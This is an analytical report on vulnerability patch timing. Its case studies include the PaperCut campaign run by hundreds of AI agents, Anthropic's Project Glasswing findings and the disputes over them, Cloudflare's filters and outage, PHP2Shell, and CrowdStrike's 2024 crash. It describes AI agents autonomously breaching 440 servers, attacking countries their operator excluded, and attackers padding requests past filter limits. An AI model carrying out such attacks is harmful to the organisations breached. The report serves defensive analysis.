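| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The first three figures come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*, and the fourth comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The last comes from Mandiant itself, in Kutscher's (2026) summary of its annual report, *M-Trends 2026*.

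The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers hit one company or thousands. The 2023 figure comes from a sample of 138 flaws. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that attackers used 97 of them before a patch existed and 41 only afterwards. The 97 exclude flaws in products that no longer receive patches.

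The average mixes these two groups, so it can fall without any attacker becoming faster. In an invented sample of ten flaws, attackers use seven of them 10 days before the patch and three of them 40 days after it, so the average is 5 days. If they instead use nine flaws 10 days before the patch and one flaw 40 days after it, the average falls to −5 days, although the delays within each group are the same.

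Some of the fall came from attackers getting faster. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives percentages for the flaws that attackers first used after a patch in 2023, which correspond to 5 of the 41 within a day of the patch, 12 within a week and 23 within a month. Only two took longer than six months, whereas in earlier years at least a quarter did. Better detection may account for part of the change, because a company that notices an attack sooner also records an earlier date. Many first attacks have no exact date, and some are known only to the month or quarter.

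The average also kept falling while the number of flaws attacked before a patch was available stayed within its usual range. Google's threat researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 such flaws in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If AI had been helping attackers find many more previously unknown flaws by then, these counts should have risen.

Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes most of them to human and organisational failures. One of the attackers' largest gains in speed came from a change in how criminals divide the work. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access to another group, which may steal data or demand a ransom. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's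 tools during the break-in.

Patches can still stop attackers who come later, as with the Follina flaw. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the July 2025 patch, and three more used it afterwards.

### The PaperCut campaign, hour by hour

A campaign in late summer 2026 shows how large the gap between the first attack and the mass attack can be. PaperCut sells software that schools, companies and other organisations use to manage printers. Two flaws in the software, used together, let an outsider take over the server it runs on. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise reconstructed most of the timeline from the attacker's machines and files.

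| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Earliest known attack, by somebody else or by persons unknown |
| 27 August | PaperCut warns its customers and publishes patches |
| 30 August | 47% of tracked installations still lack the patch |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the old and new versions |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
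| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass attack begins, with 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers taken |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last of at least 440 servers taken |

The first date comes from Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF Under Active Exploitation* (2026), and the 47% comes from Paganini's *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch* (2026).

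Time to availability, counted from public disclosure, was close to zero. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that a university customer's security team had given PaperCut information that helped it reproduce the flaw and write a fix. PaperCut also told customers that day to block access to the server from the public internet as a mitigation. But the first patch was incomplete. Researchers found ways around it, and PaperCut published a second one, according to the security blog CyberExperts. Customers on version 23 or older got no patch and had to upgrade the whole program. A strict count would therefore start availability from the second patch, at least for customers who left the server reachable from the public internet.

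Time to deployment was also short. Slightly more than half of the tracked installations had the patch after three days, compared with medians of 9 to 87 days in industry reports. The mass attack still succeeded because it came between four and five days after the patch, when a large share of servers remained vulnerable.

The number of victims comes close to *N* × S(*T*), the number of exposed systems times the share still unprotected when the attack comes. The security firm Field Effect estimated that about 1,000 PaperCut servers were reachable from the internet. If 47% of those had no patch, the attacker could reach about 470. The attacker's tool flagged 462 servers as possibly vulnerable early on, and the campaign compromised at least 440. The agreement is partly luck, because the 47% may refer to a different set of servers from the 1,000, more owners probably patched between 30 August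 and 1 September, and some victims may have installed only the first, incomplete patch.

An earlier start would have made the campaign much worse. The attacker took about 18 hours, including a long overnight pause, to get from the empty workspace to the mass attack, but began four days after the patch came out. Had the attacker begun when the patch came out, the mass attack could have started 18 hours later. About 17% of servers would have been patched by then, assuming owners patched at a steady proportional rate that reached 53% in three days. The attacker could have reached roughly 830 of the 1,000 servers.

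Mandiant's average would count the PaperCut flaws as −1 day or less, because somebody attacked PaperCut servers at least a day before the patch came out. But this campaign compromised all 440 of its servers after the patch came out, when their owners could have prevented it by installing the patch or taking the servers off the internet.

Official deadlines would have come too late. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 31 August, the day the attacker started work. CyberExperts reports that federal agencies had until mid-September to deal with them, which was about two weeks after GreyNoise recorded the last victim.

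### What the AI agents added

Attackers without AI agents had moved as fast or faster after a disclosure. The 2023 NetScaler campaign began within three days and hit more devices than the PaperCut campaign, but it reached only about 6% of vulnerable devices, compared with perhaps nine in ten in the PaperCut campaign. The comparison is loose because nobody knows whether the NetScaler attackers wanted to reach more.

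AI helped the attacker most clearly by saving labour. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files the attacker left in a publicly readable directory. The AI agents kept notes on what they had finished and what had failed, and sorted the failures by cause so that the next attempt could address them. Blackpoint concluded that AI mainly reduced human effort and hadn't produced a new kind of attack. GreyNoise told SC Media, in *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, that the agents did nearly all the tasks on their own, with a handful of human interruptions.

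Persistence mattered a great deal. On 1 September the attacker ran the tool against 517 servers, and the files list 291 failures, leaving 226. This fits GreyNoise's count of more than 223 by that night. Repeated attempts and newly found targets roughly doubled the total the next day. A human team might have given up on many of the servers where early attempts failed, because diagnosing each failure takes time.

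Breaking into a server was easier than taking over the organisation behind it.

| Result in the PaperCut campaign | Servers | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker ran commands on the server | 440 | 100% |
| Attacker collected passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Attacker got deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Attacker gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

The 440 servers belonged to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name and others that it couldn't. When the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. In other cases the attacker broke in and then did nothing for days, so the 3% may partly reflect which victims the attacker followed up. Defences also helped keep the figure low. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web filter, which sits between a server and the internet, blocked the attack. The low figure is only partly reassuring,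 because stolen credentials stay useful after the owner installs the patch, and GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to sell the access.

This evidence is a limited measure of AI's effect because nobody ran the same campaign without AI, and this attacker is well documented only because they handled files carelessly. By GreyNoise's country counts, the agents also hit 20 organisations in South Africa, Brazil and other countries that the attacker had listed as places to avoid. A more careful attacker might have been slower or left no record.

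### Project Glasswing, from finding to patch

The best-documented use of AI by defenders is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations searched their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was then withholding from the public because of the risk of misuse. In the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and the partners found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic does not report how many of the partners' flaws were patched.

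It does publish a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the 22 May counts in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November counts. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
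|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, most of them unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Findings wait first for human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step", and then for repair. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% of those as real flaws. Faster review would do little for users, though, because the repair backlog is growing too. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to maintainers, who patched about 3 a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog of 4,458, even if no new reports arrived.

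In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public, and that period had hardly begun for most flaws. Some maintainers release a fix without announcing it, so Anthropic misses it. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer explains much. By 2 November, every flaw reported by 22 May was more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, only 39% would have been patched, and many of the patches must have gone to later reports. The true share could be somewhat higher because some flaws had been counted more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November after duplicates were removed. Unannounced fixes would also raise the share.

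Anthropic also wrote in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average must leave out flaws that were still unpatched, which in May were 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

### What the critics found in the numbers

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's summary figures with Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. In June it found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026), reported 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Part of the difference may come from delays in updating the ledger, which had received only two bulk updates by then. The mismatch still makes it hard for outsiders to check the totals.

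Garrity reports that only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, had a fix. That understates the success rate, because the total includes every suspected flaw before anyone had checked it. Among the flaws that the ledger listed as fixed or reported, about 9% had a fix, or about 18% using the dashboard's count of 421 instead of 202, so most were still open by either count.

The ledger also suggests that Claude overrates how dangerous its findings are. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If the maintainers are right, some of the waiting is sensible, since they have reason to fix the dangerous flaws first. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. This becomes more likely the longer a finding waits in the first queue.

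Garrity cites one case in which a maintainer checked every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, received five, of which three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. A sample of five from one project is weak evidence about the rest, and the outside firms' 94% comes from a much larger sample. However, Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix as confirmed, so the count of confirmed flaws overstates how many findings lead to useful repairs.

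Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic withholds the data because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the flaws secret, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's own totals don't match.

### Makers that repair their own code

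Companies have patched their own code much faster than Glasswing's volunteers have patched open-source code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to search Firefox 150 and fixed the 271 vulnerabilities that turned up. An older Claude model had helped it find less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. Anthropic also reports that business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the difference to ownership, because a company can change its own code at once, while an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source code has to persuade a volunteer to fix it.

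Firefox users also benefit from getting all 271 fixes in one update. The same number of fixes spread across dozens of open-source components would take much longer to reach people, because the upstream patch gap would delay each one separately.

A release full of fixes also tells attackers where to look. The PaperCut attacker started by comparing the old version of the program with the patched one. Before a patch, a flaw that nobody has found harms nobody. Suppose attackers have a chance *p* of finding a flaw by themselves and a chance *q* of using it once the patch has pointed it out, and that they strike every open system once. Without a patch they can expect to reach *p* × *N* systems, and with one they reach *q* × *N* × S(*T*). The patch reduces the loss if

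*p* > *q* × S(*T*).

If 97% of systems are still open at the time of the attack, finding and patching the flaw helps only if attackers were almost as likely to find it without the patch as with it. If 47% are open, as with PaperCut, it helps if they were at least about half as likely. The formula leaves out the patch's protection against later attacks, which grows as more owners install it. It also treats *p* as fixed, although *p* rises as attackers get better models. That rise is the strongest argument for looking for flaws now, but the benefit still depends on how quickly owners install the patches.

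### Which interval each use of AI shortens

| Use of AI | Interval it shortens | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws before attackers do | Time to availability | 271 fixes in one Firefox release, 629 patches for open-source software |
| Writing patches for a company's own code | Time to availability, and possibly the other two if the company also runs the code | More than 2,100 patches in three weeks |
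| Testing and installing patches on owners' machines | Time to deployment and time to coverage | None reported by Anthropic or its critics |
| Turning a patch into an exploit | Time to exploit | Under four hours for PaperCut |
| Running an attack on many targets | The delay between the first victim and the mass attack | About 14 hours for PaperCut, mostly overnight |

In the second row, Anthropic counts patches but doesn't state how long each one took or whether the companies had deployed it.

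Anthropic writes that software makers are rolling out patched software "much more quickly", but its examples are all about releases. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing, and Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These changes improve time to availability, but they don't show that customers installed anything sooner. The November dashboard includes a warning that a released patch may not be widely installed.

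The tools Anthropic released with its May update help people search code, sort the findings and draft fixes, but they don't help network owners test and install those fixes. Anthropic advised owners to test and install patches faster, and to use protections that don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login.

More patches could lengthen time to deployment if owners have to test each one by hand. Qualys blamed rising volume for the slower patching it measured in 2025, before Glasswing began. If AI keeps increasing the number of patches while the same technicians install them, the gap between time to availability and time to deployment will probably widen.

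## How can coverage be raised within hours, and what does the speed cost?

Raising coverage within hours means acting on many systems at once or putting a defence in front of them, because a technician who tests and installs each patch by hand can't protect thousands of machines in a day. The available methods differ mostly in which systems they leave unprotected.

| Method | How it protects | What it misses |
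|---|---|---|
| Silent automatic update | The program fetches and installs the patch without asking | Machines that are off, opted out or no longer supported |
| Patch without a restart | Fixed code replaces flawed code in the running program | Repairs that change data already in memory |
| Filter run by a network provider | The provider blocks malicious requests before they reach the server | Traffic on other routes, and attacks the filter doesn't recognise |
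| Switching off the vulnerable feature | Nobody can run the flawed code | Features with no separate switch, or that owners can't do without |
| Disconnecting or retiring the system | Attackers can't reach it | Forgotten systems, and ones the organisation can't spare |

Automatic updating moves the decision to install an update from each owner to the software's maker. The program regularly checks the maker's server for a new version, verifies its digital signature to confirm where it came from, and installs it. Chrome updated most actively used copies within three weeks this way, but not dormant ones. Business equipment often lets owners opt out. After a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software in February 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advised customers with their own BeyondTrust machines to manually patch any that weren't subscribed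 to automatic updates.

Patching without a restart removes the wait between installing a patch and rebooting. Linux, for example, can load a corrected copy of the flawed function into memory and redirect every later call to it. This works well for small corrections. If the repair changes how the program arranges its data, the data already in memory no longer fits the new code, and a restart is usually needed. Microsoft's version for business editions of Windows 11 still required a restart every three months when it launched.

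Neither method helps a system whose maker has stopped issuing patches. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) counts web servers running Microsoft software past its normal support. More than 227,000 of them were also past the period for extended security updates. Owners can disconnect such a machine in minutes if they know about it and can work without it. According to Cisco's threat research group, Talos, some old systems go unnoticed, while others are so central that replacing or even patching them would destabilise the organisation.

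### Switching off the flawed part

Owners can sometimes block an attack by changing a setting. In 2015 a flaw called Stagefright let attackers take over Android phones, in the worst case by sending a multimedia message. Owners could block attacks sent by message by turning off automatic media downloads, months before many phones had a usable patch.

Many flaws can't be blocked by changing a setting. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, examined vulnerabilities in six programs and found protective settings for 25.2% of the vulnerabilities. The share ranged from 6.7% for Squid, a program that stores and forwards web pages, to 54.8% for Internet Explorer. The settings were also crude. One flaw in the web server lighttpd affected a single way of checking passwords, but the only setting that blocked it turned off every kind of login.

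Their system, also called Talos but unrelated to Cisco's group, adds finer switches automatically. Most programs already contain code for handling errors, such as a file that won't open. Talos finds this code and adds a switch to each function. Turning on the switch makes the function skip its normal work and report an error. Developers need to know which function contains the flaw, but not how to repair it.

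Talos's switches blocked all 11 real vulnerabilities that Huang and colleagues tested in five Linux server programs. From tests of 320 switches, they estimated that Talos could block 75.1% of potential vulnerabilities. In 71.3% of those cases the program lost only a minor function, so Talos would work acceptably for about 54% of potential vulnerabilities, roughly twice the share that ordinary settings covered. In other cases a switch could stop the program altogether, which they considered better than a break-in.

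Talos was meant to protect users while they waited for a patch, which took 52 days on average in the five open-source programs studied. AI has since made patches faster to write, so there is less need for that protection. Talos's switches could still help owners who have a patch but can't install it yet. But the switches must already be in the program and the owner has to turn them on, so Talos doesn't protect neglected machines.

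### React2Shell and a filter that came before the disclosure

A network provider can protect many customers without changing anything on their machines. Cloudflare, for example, passes visitors' requests on to its customers' websites, and its web filter blocks requests that match rules describing known attacks. One new rule can therefore protect every site whose traffic passes through the filter.

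In December 2025, a flaw called React2Shell tested whether coverage could be raised within hours. The flaw was in React, a free library for building websites, and let anyone run commands on a server with a single web request and no password. It received the maximum severity score of 10. The table combines dates from React (2025), Cloudflare's announcements, and Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet.

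| Date (2025, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November | Lachlan Davidson reports the flaw |
| 1 December | The React team has a fix and starts working with hosting companies on mitigations |
| 2 December, 17:00 | Cloudflare's filter goes live |
| 3 December | React publishes the patch and discloses the flaw, and attacks begin within hours |
| 5 December, 08:47 to 09:12 | A Cloudflare change causes an outage |
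| 8 December | Shadowserver finds more than 165,000 vulnerable internet addresses |
| 10 December | Cloudflare adds an improved rule |

Time to availability, counted from disclosure, was about minus one day for the filter and zero for the patch. Cloudflare (2025) reported no attempted attacks between switching on the filter and the public announcement. It said all customers, including those on the free plan, were automatically protected if their React traffic went through the filter. But it also told customers on paid business plans to check that they had turned on the managed rules. Free customers had these rules on by default, so they may have been more reliably protected than some paying customers.

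The filter did not protect the many vulnerable servers outside Cloudflare's network. Early counts found more than 77,000 vulnerable addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *"React2Shell" Vulnerability Actively Exploited* (2025). Shadowserver's count for 8 December was more than twice as high, and the security company Sophos reports that those addresses hosted 644,000 vulnerable domains. Cybersecurity News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* attributes the increase to better scanning, so the higher count doesn't mean that more servers had become vulnerable.

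OffSeq's *React2Shell Exploitation Escalates into Large-Scale Global Attacks, Forcing Emergency Mitigation* gives another Shadowserver count, of about 137,200 addresses. If that count came a few days later and used the same method, owners had secured only about a sixth of the exposed addresses in between. Filters may also block the scanner's test request, so these counts probably mainly cover unfiltered servers.

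Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. That isn't a count of prevented break-ins, because many of the requests came from scanning tools. Security teams ran some of these tools, and a tool may test the same site repeatedly, even if the site doesn't use React.

Attackers also tried to get around the filters. Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026) reports that GreyNoise had recorded more than 70,000 versions of the attack by early January, a sign that attackers were trying to avoid fixed patterns. Cloudflare had to add a second rule for attacks that got past the first, and its *WAF Release* (2025) describes the improved detection of 10 December. Worms can also get past filters that rely on fixed patterns.

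Attackers could also get past Cloudflare's filter with large requests. The filter inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, while Next.js, a popular framework built on React, accepted up to 1 megabyte by default, so an attacker could hide the harmful part behind filler. Free sites already had a higher inspection limit, but Cloudflare at first told paying customers to ask support for it. The React team warned site owners not to depend on hosting companies' mitigations, and Cloudflare said its filter was no substitute for patching.

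### The outage that followed

On 5 December, Cloudflare began gradually raising the inspection limit to 1 megabyte for everyone (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds.

The second change triggered an error that had sat unnoticed in Cloudflare's older software for years. Sites that ran on this software and used the managed rules, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carried, began returning error pages. Automatic alerts prompted staff to declare an incident after three minutes, and reversing the change ended the outage after 25 minutes. Sites without this protection stayed up.

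The failure came from turning off a testing tool, not from the urgent part of the work. That change didn't need to happen everywhere in seconds, and a trial on a few servers would probably have exposed the error. A similar instant change had disrupted Cloudflare's network for more than two hours on 18 November. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan to prevent a repeat, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

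Cloudflare (2026) reports that by May 2026 most of its configuration changes went out in stages, with automatic health checks and reversal. One service that runs customers' programs started this process more than 50 times in a week, so staged releases can still be frequent. That service updates free customers first and its most critical groups more slowly, which means that during an attack the most critical customers get a security fix last.

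Cloudflare's programme for safer releases itself caused an outage on 20 February. Cloudflare (2026) traces it to a change that automated the removal of customers' internet addresses, which staff had previously done by hand.

### PHP2Shell and the advice to mitigate first

In October 2026, filters were again available before the patch. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, and two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, let outsiders run code on a server. Cloudflare's filter was active at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). The security company CrowdSec had its own filter running by about 10:13. PHP's fix came out at about 14:00, judging by the intervals in CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), so Cloudflare's customers had protection about eleven hours before the patch. Cloudflare (2026)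 says its rules also check the server's replies, to stop exposed data from reaching an attacker.

Attackers may have started even earlier. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) cites Amazon as having detected an attempted attack four days before publication. The filters also explain little of the quiet in the first days. CrowdSec had found no mass attack by 26 October, which it attributed to the lack of a public exploit that worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records the first successful attack on its own deliberately vulnerable servers on 28 October, almost a week after the fix.

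That week helped owners who could patch. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, so their owners must upgrade, get a fix from another supplier or rely on a filter. Filters also don't protect equipment that isn't behind them. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and that the attacks led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. A firewall's control page is probably seldom behind another company's web filter.

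Coker's article centres on advice from Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec. He told a Dublin conference in November 2026 that organisations should measure their mean time to mitigate instead of their mean time to patch. O'Brien cited the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that puts the average time from disclosure to attack at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, and projects one minute for 2027. The projection extends a short trend and may be wrong, but even one day is too short for most manual patching.

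O'Brien's other example was an attack by AI agents on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026. Defenders detected it after 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later, and needed another nine hours to contain it. Most of the delay came between detection and response, and faster detection could have saved at most 19 minutes. O'Brien recommends measures that can be in place before anyone knows of a flaw, including letting only approved programs run, giving each account and AI agent as few permissions as possible, and inspecting data before it leaves a device.

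Symantec sells such protections, and Cloudflare, which made a similar argument in 2026, sells filters. Their advice still fits the evidence for attacks that come within a day. But mean time to mitigate can mislead in the same way as mean time to patch if companies calculate it only from the systems they have mitigated. An owner who stops after adding a filter also stays exposed to the next version of the attack.

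### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike showed how quickly a defence can reach millions of machines, and what happens if it contains a mistake. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and watches for signs of an attack. The Stack explains that Falcon received two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and early adopters, and customers could choose which machines received them. Small files describing new attack techniques went to customers without that early release or choice of machines.

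On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike (2024) released one of these small files to gather data on possible new attack methods. The program that checked such files expected 21 input values, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several failings. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and macOS machines didn't use the file and kept working.

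CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Few patches have reached so many machines so quickly. By comparison, nearly half of tracked PaperCut servers still lacked the patch for them three days after its release.

Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but didn't repair machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again on every restart before they could download a correction, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of its pre-update level by the afternoon of 29 July, Pacific time. That was almost eleven days after the release, about 200 times as long as the file had been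 live.

The 99% refers to all of CrowdStrike's Windows installations, not only those that crashed. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the remaining 1% could be ordinary variation or include machines that nobody had yet repaired.

CrowdStrike (2024) then promised to send these files to a small test group first and to the rest in stages, while monitoring the machines for problems. By August it had added further release stages and acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of the machines that crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

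### What a staged release costs

A staged release leaves most systems unprotected while the first group tests the update. Suppose a maker has a patch for a million machines, and one update in a thousand crashes every machine that installs it. If all the machines get the patch at once, the expected number of crashes is 1,000. If 1% get it first and the maker always catches a fault there, the expected number is 10.

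The staged release delays the patch for most machines. In the slow version, another 9% of machines get the patch after one hour and the remaining 90% after three hours. In the fast version, these two groups get it after 5 and 15 minutes. The table shows how many machines attackers would break into during the wait, at three attack speeds.

| Share of open machines taken (invented) | Break-ins during the three-hour release | Break-ins during the 15-minute release |
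|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | about 40 | about 3 |
| 1% a day | about 1,200 | about 100 |
| 17% an hour | about 400,000 | about 42,000 |

The last row matches the first hour of the PaperCut mass attack, when attackers broke into 78 organisations out of perhaps 470 open servers. At that speed, even a 15-minute wait does far more harm than the crashes it prevents would. If attackers take 1% of the open machines a month, waiting three hours is clearly worthwhile. If a crash does as much harm as a break-in, the three-hour release is better as long as attackers take less than about 0.85% of the open machines a day. If a crash does a tenth of the harm, the limit is about 0.085% a day.

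The expected number of crashes understates the risk of simultaneous release, because 1,000 expected crashes among a million machines can mean a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them fail together. A hospital can usually cope with a few broken computers, but not with losing nearly all of them at once, when other hospitals also need technicians.

A hijacked update channel is more dangerous than a faulty update, because the attacker chooses what every machine installs. In 2017 attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data at companies around the world. Recorded Future's *February 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) attributes a more recent supply-chain attack, on the text editor Notepad++, to Lotus Blossom, a group suspected of working for the Chinese state.

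Staged release limits this danger only if the malicious update can be detected early. Malware that wipes disks immediately would show up in the first group. The backdoor that attackers hid in SolarWinds' network-management software in 2020 stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so it would have passed any test lasting a few hours. An attacker who controls the release system could also skip the stages. Signing keys that no employee can use alone and independent checks of a release's contents protect better against hijacking than a slower rollout does.

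### Evidence for the right pace

The best pace for a rollout depends first on how fast attackers are compromising vulnerable systems when the patch comes out. Sensor networks already measure part of this. CrowdSec counted about 130 new sources of PHP2Shell requests a day over the first weekend, and the steady rate supported a cautious rollout. However, request counts are only a rough proxy for break-ins, and a sudden mass attack like the one on PaperCut gives little warning, so a software maker would need to be able to speed up a release already under way.

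Makers would also need to know how often their updates fail and how soon the failures appear. Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes after its 5 December change, so a first stage of five or ten minutes would probably have caught the fault. A fault that appears only when an accounting program closes the month would pass a stage of several days. Cloudflare's accounts of its outages don't include how many instant changes went out safely for each one that failed. If companies published that number, along with the delay before each fault appeared, others could estimate how much safety each extra hour of staging adds.

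The harm of a crash differs between owners. In *AI attackers strike in minutes, making safe patching critical* (Knight, 2026), Tyler Lynch of IBM, which sells patching software, argues that safety is almost more important than patching for banks, hospitals and governments. An hour-long crash of a shop's website loses sales, while one of a hospital's record system may delay treatment. A single rollout pace will therefore be wrong for many customers. Makers could let owners choose their place in the queue, but if most ask to go last, the first group may be too small or too uniform to reveal faults.

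How easily the maker can undo an update matters at least as much. Cloudflare reversed its change remotely in about a minute once its engineers had found the cause, but CrowdStrike couldn't reach the machines it had crashed. A provider can therefore justify releasing a filter rule to everyone within minutes during an attack if the filter lets traffic through when it fails and engineers can still reach the controls. Software that runs deep inside an operating system needs a test group even in an emergency, unless each machine can return to its last working version by itself.

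## Do the three intervals separate in the same way for vaccines and encryption?

The three intervals come in the same order for vaccines and encryption as for software patches, and the gaps are also long, but the delays have different causes. Every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to a person who agrees to have it. A new encryption method protects a connection only if the computers at both ends support it.

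### COVID-19 vaccines in rich and poor countries

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020. Vaccine makers could work from the sequence without a sample of the virus, and three days later Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their vaccine. But nobody knew yet whether it worked. In the large trials that began in July, tens of thousands of volunteers got either a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the groups.

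Britain authorised the first vaccine with full trial results on 2 December. *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts on vaccine policy, puts the interval from genome to approval at 326 days. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose outside a trial to 8 December. Time to availability was therefore almost eleven months, although the design took only three days.

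Time to deployment was twice as long as time to availability. About half of the world's people had received at least one dose by early November 2021, 22 months after the genome was published. The table gives approximate shares of people vaccinated one and two years after the first dose was given, based on counts that Our World in Data collected from governments.

| People with at least one dose | December 2021 | December 2022 |
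|---|---|---|
| World | 55% | 68% |
| High-income countries | 75% | 80% |
| Low-income countries | 6% | 25% |

Low-income countries were still far from half coverage after two years, and the world never came near 95%. The counts also overstate protection, because most of the vaccines needed two doses and protection against infection faded within months. Someone who had both doses in early 2021 may have had little protection against infection left when the omicron variant arrived at the end of the year.

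COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, wanted every country to reach 20% coverage by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization wanted 40%. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 40 countries missed the lower target and more than 90 missed the higher one. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, based on officially reported deaths. It also estimates that in low-income countries, meeting the 20% target would have averted 45% more deaths and meeting the 40% target 111% more, even with no vaccine invented sooner.

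### What the 100 Days Mission would speed up

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed that the world should be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat, about a third of the time it took for COVID-19. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies support the plan, known as the 100 Days Mission.

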